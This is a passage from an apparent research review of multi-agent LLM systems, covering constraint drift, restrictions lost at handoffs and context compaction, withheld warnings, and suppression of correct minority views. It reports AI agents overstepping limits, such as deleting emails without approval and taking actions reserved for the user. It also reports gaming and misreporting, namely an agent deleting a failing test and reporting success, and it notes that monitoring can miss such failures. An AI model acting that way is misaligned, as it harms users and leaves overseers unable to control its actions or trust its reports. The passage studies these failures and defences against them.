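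The tasks are synthetic, with fixed permissions and short lists of possible actions. Sun and colleagues say their approach still needs testing on real jobs, which involve new approvals, tool results and chances to ask questions.

### Constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had already described a similar loss over a whole job. It calls this constraint drift, meaning that a safety rule loses its "operational force" as agents work. A rule has this force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the authority behind the action and can be checked against the action's effects. It must also be possible to work out afterwards why the system allowed the action. "Do not run the migration" could remain in the orchestrator's history and meet none of these conditions if the agent doing the work is told only to finish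 the database job.

Li and colleagues give examples of how this can happen in programming. An agent's memory turns "do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) into "clean up irrelevant files". An agent with permission to read some settings delegates the work, and the next agent takes this as permission to edit them. A secret key ends up in a message between agents, where a check of the final answer wouldn't catch it. A log shows that an agent deleted a file but not who authorised the deletion. An agent under pressure to succeed may delete a failing test and report success.

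One proposal is to keep each critical rule as a signed record outside the conversation. The record would include the rule's scope, expiry and version, and a test that software can run. Before an agent deletes a file, sends data to an outsider or takes another serious action, the software would check the action against the current record and log the decision. If an agent softened the rule's wording in a summary, the recorded rule would stay the same.

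Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal works only if every critical action goes through the check and the software's test captures what the rule means. "No migration before a successful test restore" might convert into such a test fairly easily, but "Be careful with this data" would not, and they would leave rules of that kind to written policy or human review. They also acknowledge that heavy checking would slow agents down, so they would reserve it for serious or irreversible actions.

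Li and colleagues used AgentLeak, a collection of 4,979 recorded runs in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Private information had leaked into the final output in 27.2 per cent of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8 per cent. Filtering the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9 per cent but left leaks into messages unchanged. When they also filtered the messages and shared memory, leaks into messages fell to 3.3 per cent and leaks into memory from 46.7 to 2.7 per cent.

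This is good evidence that a clean final answer can hide violations earlier in a job, but weaker evidence of drift. Li and colleagues didn't track how the privacy rule changed from message to message, so the agents may never have applied it to their internal messages. They also applied the filters to recordings, so no agent had to continue working after a filter removed something. In a further test, the strictest filter stopped every leak but also removed all the information that the final output was allowed to contain. A better-tuned filter kept all of that information but let leaks through in 1.7 per cent of runs.

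### Lost restrictions and forbidden actions in working teams

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift more directly, with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Each task combines work the user wants with actions the user has reserved for explicit approval. For example, an agent that has to draft a referral letter also has a tool that could fax it. A language model judged whether the restriction had weakened or disappeared by the time it reached the agent doing the work, and fixed rules determined whether any agent had taken a reserved action. The paper calls a run a near miss if the restriction was lost but no agent took a reserved action.

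The difference between the two measures is largest when the lead agent and the agents below it use different models. These are averages over four arrangements with supervisors, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano:

| Lead agent | Agents doing the work | Restriction lost | Reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
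| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often lost the restriction when it restated the task, and 92 per cent of the losses in the all-Sol teams happened at the first handoff. These losses seldom did any harm because Sol also tended to hold back when it was the one acting. Nano showed much less restraint, and a developer who tested Sol alone before pairing it with cheaper workers would have had no warning of this. The mixed team also did worse than the all-Nano team, apparently because Nano passed the restriction on more reliably as lead.

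However, lost restrictions can't account for all the violations. With Qwen3.7 Plus and three levels of supervisors, agents carried out reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the judge found a lost restriction in only 1.3 per cent. In a comparison with human labels, the judge caught 83 per cent of losses, so the ones it missed can't explain a gap this size unless it did much worse on these runs. Otherwise, most of the agents that overstepped had received a restriction that still looked intact.

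Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. One derives a policy from the user's original request, keeps it outside the chain and checks every tool call against it. This reduced reserved actions with every set of models, but lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow it but not widen it. This stopped every reserved action but blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the tool calls the tasks required, because agents cut permissions that later agents needed. Li and colleagues propose combining a central record with permissions that agents pass down, and these results favour the central record.

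Restrictions seem to work better when the acting agent gets them in full. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace where the agents could take a forbidden action but always had a permitted way to finish. Agents crossed a boundary in 87 per cent of runs when a summary of their history left out the restrictions, and in no runs when the summary kept them. The restrictions were left out entirely rather than softened, so the 87 per cent isn't comparable with Sun and colleagues' figures.

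Agents may stop obeying even a complete restriction over a long conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested standing instructions in the prompts of 12 models. With Mistral Large 3, obedience to prohibitions fell from 73 per cent at the fifth turn to 33 per cent at the sixteenth, while the model continued to do everything it was required to do. Repeating the prohibitions early enough restored obedience. Gamage notes that ordinary monitoring can miss this failure, because an agent that has stopped obeying a prohibition may still produce all the audit signals its instructions require.

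## Agents that withhold information and agents that ignore it

Some concerns go unaddressed because the first agent in a chain doesn't report them or the last one ignores them, rather than because they are lost in transit. If most failures happen this way, a developer who improves only the relaying will gain very little.

Two large studies of failed runs rarely found agents withholding information or ignoring one another, but this is weak evidence that these failures are rare, because a transcript seldom shows what an agent knew and didn't write. Experiments that give each agent different evidence can show it, and in some of them agents both failed to share what they knew and failed to use what others shared.

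### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a catalogue of the ways teams of agents fail. Six expert annotators read 150 traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without set categories, described each problem they saw, grouped similar descriptions, and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

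Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. To measure agreement, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, or 88 per cent of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model apply the definitions to many more traces. It was 94 per cent accurate against human labels, with a kappa of 0.77.

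The catalogue has fourteen failure modes in three groups. The figures below come from the latest version. They add up to about 100, so they are shares of all labels rather than of traces, each of which can have several labels.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
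| | Losing the recent conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
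| | Checking nothing or too little | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, describes an early version of the study that covered five agent frameworks and 150 tasks. A later version covered seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks, and the one published at the NeurIPS conference, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, has more than 1,600 labelled traces. All three versions list fourteen failure modes in three groups, although the first group's name changed from specification problems to system design. The systems and the amount of automatic labelling also changed, so each category's share of failures isn't comparable across versions.

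### The phone agent that didn't mention the username

Cemri and colleagues define information withholding as an agent failing to share important information that could affect other agents' decisions. In their example, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to look up some contacts and to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but tries the email address anyway. The login fails, and the phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor about the requirement. The supervisor doesn't ask what went wrong, and it gives up after several more attempts.

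An agent ignores another agent's input when it fails to properly consider what that agent has said or recommended. In the migration example, the orchestrator's trace would contain the subagent's warning about the untested backups, then the command that starts the migration, with no sign in between that the orchestrator had weighed the warning.

Together the two modes account for 2.75 per cent of the labels. Agents repeating steps they had already finished account for more than five times as many. But these numbers depend on where the boundaries between modes are drawn. In the phone example, the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification, and the phone agent acted against what it had just read. An annotator could reasonably label the example as withholding, as either of these other failures, or as all three, and the other two labels are much more common in the table.

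The definition of withholding also covers agents that fail to pass on what they were told. An orchestrator that reads the warning but leaves it out of its instructions to the next agent is withholding information, as is a subagent that never reports it. A count of withholding cases therefore can't show whether the first agent stayed silent or a later one dropped the message.

### Discussions that ended with the wrong answer

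Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied discussions instead of chains. Typically, three, five or seven agents first answered a question independently. In each later round, they read one another's answers, confidence and explanations and could revise their own. Discussions lasted at most five rounds and stopped early if the agents agreed. If they never agreed, a moderator chose an answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The agents used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

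Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had more than one round. Pitre and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano to summarise each of these failures and assign every label that applied. They also had three people annotate each of 200 failures. These annotators first described the problems without seeing the categories, and 93.4 per cent of the problems they described fitted one of the detailed labels.

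Only 29 of the 3,211 failures (0.9 per cent) were labelled as involving poor information sharing, and 156 (4.9 per cent) as involving agents that ignored evidence or challenged it only weakly. A failure of recovery, in which the group didn't fix its error even though the discussion contained a correction, an alternative answer or new evidence, appeared in 94.9 per cent. Premature agreement appeared in 59.6 per cent.

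The 94.9 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because every discussion in the sample had at least two rounds and ended with a wrong answer, so almost by definition the agents had failed to recover. A comparison with 500 discussions that ended correctly is more useful. Agents made reasoning errors in 35 per cent of both the successful and the failed discussions. Failures of recovery appeared in 37 per cent of the successful discussions and 94 per cent of the failed ones from the same six question sets. Successful groups therefore seem to have made reasoning errors as often but corrected more of them.

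Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups were labelled differently. The model that labelled the successful discussions did so without seeing how they had ended, while the procedure for the failed ones was to look for the causes of a known failure. Communication errors were labelled more often in successes (34.6 per cent) than in failures (18.4 per cent). Pitre and colleagues attribute this to the first procedure reporting minor problems, such as weakly challenged reasoning, that the second left out. They therefore interpret only large gaps. If they are right, 156 is probably an undercount, since labelling the failures in the same way as the successes would have found more cases of weakly challenged evidence.

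Better evidence reduced failures far more than any change to the team. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve the documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall.

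### When the minority is right

A subagent that finds a problem is often the only agent that knows about it. The closest equivalent in Pitre and colleagues' data is a discussion in which only a minority of agents start with the right answer. The table shows how often such a minority did and did not change the group's final answer, as percentages of all discussions, including those that ended correctly.

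| Question set | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 1.88% | 28.75% |
| FinQA (finance) | 6.17% | 16.33% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 6.42% | 15.17% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 9.92% | 12.33% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.00% | 9.17% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.38% | 1.77% |
| Overall | 5.78% | 13.50% |

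Overall, a correct minority prevailed about 30 per cent of the time ($5.78/(5.78+13.50)$), but only about 6 per cent of the time on moral judgements. This may be partly because a dissenter on a moral question has little evidence to point to. Other factors must also matter, since minorities did clearly worse on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, even though both depend on documents.

These figures don't show that the agents were wrong to follow the majority. When the majority started out right, it kept its answer about nine times in ten, and in many of those discussions a dissenter was probably wrong. Giving every dissenter more weight would let some correct minorities prevail but would also overturn some correct majorities. The tradeoff is different for a blocker, because checking whether anyone has tested the backups takes much less work than recovering from a failed migration.

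Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The agents made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minorities more often. Pitre and colleagues compared teams on the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the increase in suppression. Part of the increase might occur because larger teams have a correct minority more often. If each agent independently has a 30 per cent chance of starting with the right answer, the chance that a team has a correct minority is 44 per cent with three agents and 79 per cent with seven. Real agents make similar mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but suppression could increase with team size even if teams were no more likely to suppress any given correct minority.

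Larger teams also coped badly with agents that said they didn't know. In 37.3 per cent of the failures with seven agents, the discussion never recovered after an agent gave no answer, compared with 20.9 per cent of the other failures. In a related experiment, Pitre and colleagues counted an agent as failing to recover if it later abstained again or copied another agent's answer without engaging with the evidence behind it. Copying would hide the earlier uncertainty, much as losing a hedge does in a chain.

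*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in agents that estimated the probability of market outcomes. In one case, the agents criticised one another's estimates and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance.

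The second case is closer to a chain of subagents. An agent in a chain usually reads one message and has no other views to compare it with, so it may be more likely to believe too much than too little. Zeng's weak relays similarly passed on a planted wrong name about as reliably as the right one. The rates at which discussions suppress minority views therefore probably don't apply to chains. An orchestrator that merges several reports is an exception, because one subagent may report that the backups are untested while four others report that everything is ready.

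### What low counts can and can't show

The two studies show that most visible failures in these systems have causes other than agents withholding information from each other. A developer whose agents keep repeating finished steps or agreeing too early should probably fix those problems first. But the studies don't show that agents rarely leave out something important.

An annotator can label information as withheld only if they know the agent had it. They could do so in the phone example because the documentation appeared in the trace, next to the message that left it out. If an agent never opened the restore log, it had nothing to withhold, and the trace contains no error at that point. The trace also gives no sign that an agent noticed something odd if the agent never wrote it down. Shi and colleagues argue that much of an agent's uncertainty disappears this way.

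Automatic labelling adds to the difficulty. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, tested several language models on MAST's labelled traces. Five open-weight models or model families, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, found only 6 to 35 per cent of the labels present, although they were 60 to 69 per cent accurate overall. The o1 model that Cemri and colleagues used did much better, but a good overall score can hide poor performance on a rare label. If agents withheld information in 1 per cent of traces, a judge that never used that label would be 99 per cent accurate on it.

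A failure mode's share of labels can also be much smaller than the share of runs it appears in. If failed runs averaged five labels each, a mode with 0.85 per cent of the labels would appear in about 4 per cent of those runs. The average of five is only illustrative, since the true figure depends on the traces.

Pitre and colleagues' main sample also contains only discussions that ended with a wrong result. A sample like this would leave out a migration that ran on untested backups and happened to go well, even though the warning reached no one.

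### Splitting the evidence between agents

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* uses made-up tasks for which the best possible answer can be calculated. The experimenters hand out the evidence, so they know exactly what each agent had and what its partner needed. In most of the tasks, agents choose facts and a program copies them unchanged into messages. The copying loses nothing, so any failure in these tasks comes from what an agent chose to send, the form of its report or how the recipient used it.

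A sender that is willing to share information may still leave out the fact that matters because it doesn't know what the reader needs. In one task, an agent holds a table of 16 or 64 error codes, each with a yes-or-no decision about service, and a second agent, the reader, knows which code has come up. When the table holder had to send its message without knowing the code, a fixed rule sent as many rows as fit into 64 tokens, and the reader got 74 of 100 cases right. When the reader sent the code first, the table holder could reply with the one relevant row, and Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters each got all 100 right.

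A sender that doesn't know which of $K$ yes-or-no entries the reader needs must send about $K$ bits to be reliable. If the reader asks first, the question takes $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one. Asking first therefore reduces the total from about 64 bits to 7 for 64 entries, and from about 1,024 bits to 11 for 1,024 entries.

In the migration example, a delegation message that said "we plan to migrate the database tonight" would act like the question in the lookup task. But this helps only if the orchestrator knows roughly what to ask. An orchestrator that has never considered restore tests would need to ask a broader question, such as whether there is any reason not to migrate.

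Asking first isn't always necessary. When the table holder used a compact code instead of listing each row, tables of up to 64 entries fitted into one message, and the reader got every sampled case right without asking a question. A subagent whose findings fit comfortably into its report can send them all.

A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, showed a failure that resembles ordinary withholding. The agent that knew the error code left it out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, even though the other agent, which held the table, needed it to reply usefully. The pair got 35 cases right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got with the fixed rule. With both Qwen models, the table holder received the code every time, so this kind of omission probably depends a lot on the model.

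Readers also made errors when the message was complete. The full compact code for a table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen 27B found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when given the same message and a reasoning allowance of 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. The errors arose in reading the message, so a better relay would not have prevented them.

The same experiments also measure how much decisions worsen when agents report accurate probabilities instead of their evidence, a failure that an annotator would struggle to find in any trace. One agent saw a customer's requirements, another saw a product's specifications, and each reported the probability that the product was suitable. Both Qwen models reported the probabilities that their own evidence justified. Combining these probabilities with the best available formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60,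 while forwarding the specifications gave 60 out of 60.

This loss can be predicted. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $U$ everything the agents privately observed, $S$ what they all know and $P^*$ their exact probability reports. The expected penalty for using the reports instead of the observations is

$$\Delta_P = I(Y;U\mid S,P^*)$$

which is the information about the outcome that someone with only the reports is still missing. With Qwen 27B, the measured penalty was within 0.02 nats of this prediction in all nine settings tested (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

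Real messages are less structured than those in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, which acknowledges that its synthetic tasks and messages may not represent other settings. The paper suggests HiddenBench, a benchmark that spreads the evidence among the agents, as a next test.

### Doubting a message without having a better answer

An agent may also doubt the information it receives without improving the result. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often agents changed an answer and whether the new answer was right. It tested three agents debating for five rounds and a single agent reviewing its own answer. The tasks were school, competition and other difficult maths problems, along with graduate-level science questions.

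They call a changed answer a "detection", but the term needs care. An agent that had doubts and kept the answer doesn't count, while one that changed its answer by chance does. These are the results for debates on the harder maths problems:

| Model | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13.35% | 80.34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.15% | 78.66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.12% | 73.13% |
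| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.26% | 64.35% |

Gemini changed its answers about a seventh as often as GPT-4.1, even though the two began with similar accuracy (79 and 76 per cent). But when any of the models changed an answer, the new one was usually wrong, with the share of wrong answers ranging from 53 to 94 per cent across 14 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

Nilayam and colleagues infer that adding agents or rounds can't improve accuracy while most changed answers are wrong. This doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. The harm depends on how often agents abandon a right answer. On competition maths problems, 84 per cent of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, but its accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 per cent after the debate. The researchers suggest that majority voting accounts for the gain.

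Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2 per cent of changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65 per cent of them, and about 34 per cent of the new answers were right. If all of those had been wrong before, the corrections would have raised accuracy by about 7.4 points. But accuracy fell by 2 points, so about 9.4 per cent of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, which is more than 40 per cent of the changes. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read may explain some of this discrepancy, but they made up less than 6 per cent of the total.

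The agents in these experiments had no new evidence, only their own reasoning or one another's. An orchestrator that doubts a report about backups can send someone to read the logs, so its revisions should be better than theirs. It would do worse if it settled the doubt without checking and changed "found no restore test" to "restore test completed in March".

In both arrangements, agents also had to answer every time. An agent in a real job can pass a doubt on to someone who can settle it, even if it has no better answer itself. An agent that receives a blocker needs even less, because it can hold the migration without knowing whether the backups work.

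## Summaries written from earlier summaries

A message between agents is usually much shorter than the work behind it, and the agent that writes the next message usually has only this one to go on. Either fact could explain why long chains lose information. Developers should allow longer messages if the problem is length, and give agents the original material if the problem is that they lack it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

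### Worlds with hidden rules

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds and did not tell the agents the rules or the goal. An agent reads a screen, replies with up to five short actions and reads the next screen. The attempt, which Liu calls a life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends it early. The score is the number of marks the agent earned, from 0 to 5. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. The agent has to work out these rules from how the lamps change and how lives end.

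Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so the next player can use a note that states a rule but not one that records a winning sequence of moves. Each world also came with a designer's note that stated all its rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with this note and 0.6 per cent without it.

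In the basic chain, eight agents play one life each. Each agent starts with a note of at most 300 characters from the previous one, then writes a new note based on the old note and its own life. For comparison, a single agent plays all eight lives in one conversation and keeps everything it has seen. All six models did worse in the chain. Over the last four lives, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 marks, or 19 to 48 per cent of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. For four of the models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life.

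### What each kind of compression costs

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. The agent changes after every life, each note compresses what its writer knows, and most notes compress an earlier note. Liu ran two more chains to separate these effects. In one, each new agent reads the complete record of the earlier lives and writes no notes. In the other, each agent plays from a 300-character note, as in the basic chain, but can read the complete record when it writes the next note.

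Let $M$ be the single agent's average score, $F$ the score of the chain that passes on the full record, $C$ the score of the chain whose writers can read the record, and $R$ the score of the basic chain. The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The part $M-F$ is the cost of changing the agent, since both sides have the full history. The part $F-C$ is the cost of fitting that history into 300 characters once. The part $C-R$ is the cost of writing each note from the previous note, since the limit is the same on both sides. Liu measured all three parts for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model lost the most:

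| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did not clearly increase the loss. Letting the writers read the record recovered 82 per cent of the loss for Astra and 70 per cent for Sol, without making the notes longer. It recovered only 40 per cent for Terra, the weakest of the three, because Terra also lost a lot when it summarised a full record.

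The 82 per cent somewhat overstates the recovery. Astra's fresh agents did better than its single agent, which makes the total loss smaller and the share recovered larger. Counting only the two losses from compression, repetition accounts for 60 per cent with Astra, 69 with Sol and 47 with Terra. Choosing the worst worlds probably also inflates the recovery, since part of the loss there would be bad luck that a new chain might not repeat. On all 56 worlds, Sol's writers recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61 per cent.

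Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's basic chain scored 1.65 with notes of 300 characters and 3.83 with notes of 1,500, slightly above the 3.47 it reached with short notes and the full record. Notes of 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu suggests that a longer note partly replaces the record because it can hold raw observations as well as conclusions. When the writers could already read the record, raising the limit to 1,500 characters did not improve the score. The harm therefore comes mostly from combining short notes with writers who have seen nothing else, and a developer can reduce it by changing either one.

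Changing the instructions had much less effect. Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open.

### Concerns that one agent already understands

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, and a rule that takes several lives to work out can't yet be stated as one. The evidence for the rule is scattered over those lives, and each writer leaves out observations that don't seem to matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The loss was 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that Sol could solve within two lives, and 1.01 marks in the 23 that it solved only after the fourth life or never.

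Liu also had a model check each note against the list of the world's rules. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89 per cent of the time with Sol and 87 per cent with Astra. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 or 15 per cent of the time. Wrong statements were uncommon, but the next note repeated 60 per cent of them with Sol and 49 per cent with Astra.

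The warning about untested backups is like a rule that a note already states, because the subagent has understood the problem and written it down, and later agents only have to keep it. The rate at which notes kept a stated rule is therefore a better guide to the warning's chances of surviving than the total loss. But that rate comes from an unusual setting, in which the notes were very short and each writer was also trying to add what it had just learned. Every writer also had good reason to keep a rule, since it helps the next player reach the goal, whereas a blocker like the untested backups gets in the way of the goal.

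Some concerns do resemble the hidden rules. Suppose one subagent notices that the backup files have been shrinking for a month, and a later one notices that the customer table has been growing. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the backups are incomplete. The orchestrator will probably leave the file sizes out of its summary, and then no agent can make the connection. Full records help most with concerns like this.

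Liu acknowledges that the worlds are small and artificial and doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in real work. The paper is a single-author preprint, its code isn't public, and its full breakdown covers only three models, all from OpenAI.

### Showing a later stage the original problem

Two studies by another team tested re-grounding on problems with a single correct answer. In *The Decomposition Tax*, each stage of a pipeline saw either only the previous stage's output or, with re-grounding, the original problem as well. The largest gain was on a set of competition maths problems, where Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 per cent without re-grounding and 55.5 per cent with it. The same model solved 79.5 per cent in a single call.

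This pattern was fairly general. Wherever a single call beat the pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63 per cent of the loss from splitting up the job. The re-grounded pipelines read and wrote a median of only 1.17 times as many tokens.

The researchers built a pipeline whose second stage received a full restatement of the problem but passed on only a condensed list, from which the third stage had to solve it. With all seven models tested, showing the problem again to the third stage helped more than showing it to the second. Showing it to the third stage alone raised Gemma 3 12B's score by 23.5 points, nearly all of the 25.0-point gain from showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage alone lowered the score by 2.5 points, because that stage still condensed the problem before passing it on. In the migration example, the agent about to run the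 migration needs to see the subagent's report. Giving the report to the orchestrator a second time would do little if the orchestrator then wrote the same short summary.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* finds that whether a later stage can undo an earlier mistake depends on re-derivability, meaning how much of what the stage needs it can rebuild from the original problem. The researchers planted a false calculation and a wrong answer in the first stage's message. The four models then kept between 23 and 67 per cent of the accuracy that the same pipeline achieved without the fault. Re-grounding all three later stages in the original problem raised this to between 69 and 96 per cent.

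Nearly all of this gain came from the first repair. With Qwen3-14B, showing the problem only to the stage that received the false message raised the share from 37 to 76 per cent. This added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918. Also showing the problem to the two later stages brought no further gain.

Passing every earlier stage's output down the chain, as developers sometimes do, did not make up for leaving out the problem. Those outputs contained the false answer but not the problem. Accuracy rose with all four models when the researchers added the problem to this history. When the later stages already had the problem, adding the history made no measurable difference with three models and lowered the fourth's accuracy by 7.5 points.

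The same was true of an extra agent that inspected the work. An inspector that could see the problem scored 36 to 61 points higher than one that couldn't. The inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers with the two Qwen models. On pipelines with no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 points with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers treat the inspector results as exploratory. All the tasks in this study have checkable answers.

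The two studies got different results from showing only part of the original. In *The Decomposition Tax*, showing half the problem recovered almost nothing, while in the re-derivability study, accuracy rose fairly steadily as more of the words became visible. A developer who includes only part of the original to save tokens therefore can't count on a proportional benefit.

### An untested backup can't be worked out from the plan

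In these pipelines, the original problem contained everything needed for the answer, so an agent that received a wrong total could ignore it and redo the sum.

The plan for the database migration, by contrast, might tell the agent to pause the application, check that last night's backup exists, change the records and restart. These steps could be the same whether or not anyone had ever tested a restore, so the agent can't discover that the test is missing by rereading the plan. An inspector with only the plan and the orchestrator's summary, like the earlier inspector, couldn't see the problem and might well approve the migration.

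The value of re-grounding depends on which original text the agent gets. The user's first message restores any restrictions the user set, such as "don't touch the billing tables", but not something a subagent discovered an hour later. For that, the agent needs the subagent's report, ideally in the subagent's own words.

The report in the example is only four sentences long, so copying it into every later message would add little text. Copying it would also preserve all four parts of the blocker, which stopped executors from taking forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' repair experiments.

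### Restrictions that vanish at compaction

Compaction routinely causes the same problem, even for an agent working alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Facts Without Rules*, examines what happens to side constraints, which are user instructions that limit how an agent does its task and stay in force for the rest of the session.

In the first test, an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history into a summary, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30. Repeating the constraint straight after compaction reduced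 the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Some agents broke a rule they could still read, as happened in several experiments on blockers.

Wang and colleagues then added 15 constraints to long conversations, agent logs and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. Some of the loss probably comes from the test design. The researchers joined separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so a summariser might reasonably drop an instruction from an earlier topic as no longer relevant. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues (bug reports and change requests) that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of these.

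These losses occurred in a single compaction, so repeated summarization can't explain them, but the length of the history seems to. On the agent logs, the summaries kept around 90 per cent of the constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the rate fell as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories were compressed much more. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often. Stating a constraint emphatically or repeating it also helped, but neither made the summaries reliable.

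A separate list of constraints worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, pick out the constraints and append them to each summary. This kept more than 90 per cent of the constraints in all three settings, and agents chose the compliant option in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions. The list would not have helped with the backups, because the small model would never have read a subagent's report. A system that has to preserve concerns as well as instructions would also need to read the agents' reports, which are much longer than the user's messages.

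### Why benchmark scores barely fall

Although compaction loses a lot of information, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agents that go through it many times mostly don't do badly at long tasks. They ran agents on three long benchmarks, in which the agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from their behaviour or trained small language models. They varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens at once, hardly changed, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller limit, which scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

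Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. The goal never changes, and the agent saves its code and results to files, so if it forgets what it has done, it can read them and continue. An instruction that appears only in the conversation has no such copy. The program-rebuilding task began with three rules, which banned copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that wasn't original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the agent was explicitly asked to include constraints.

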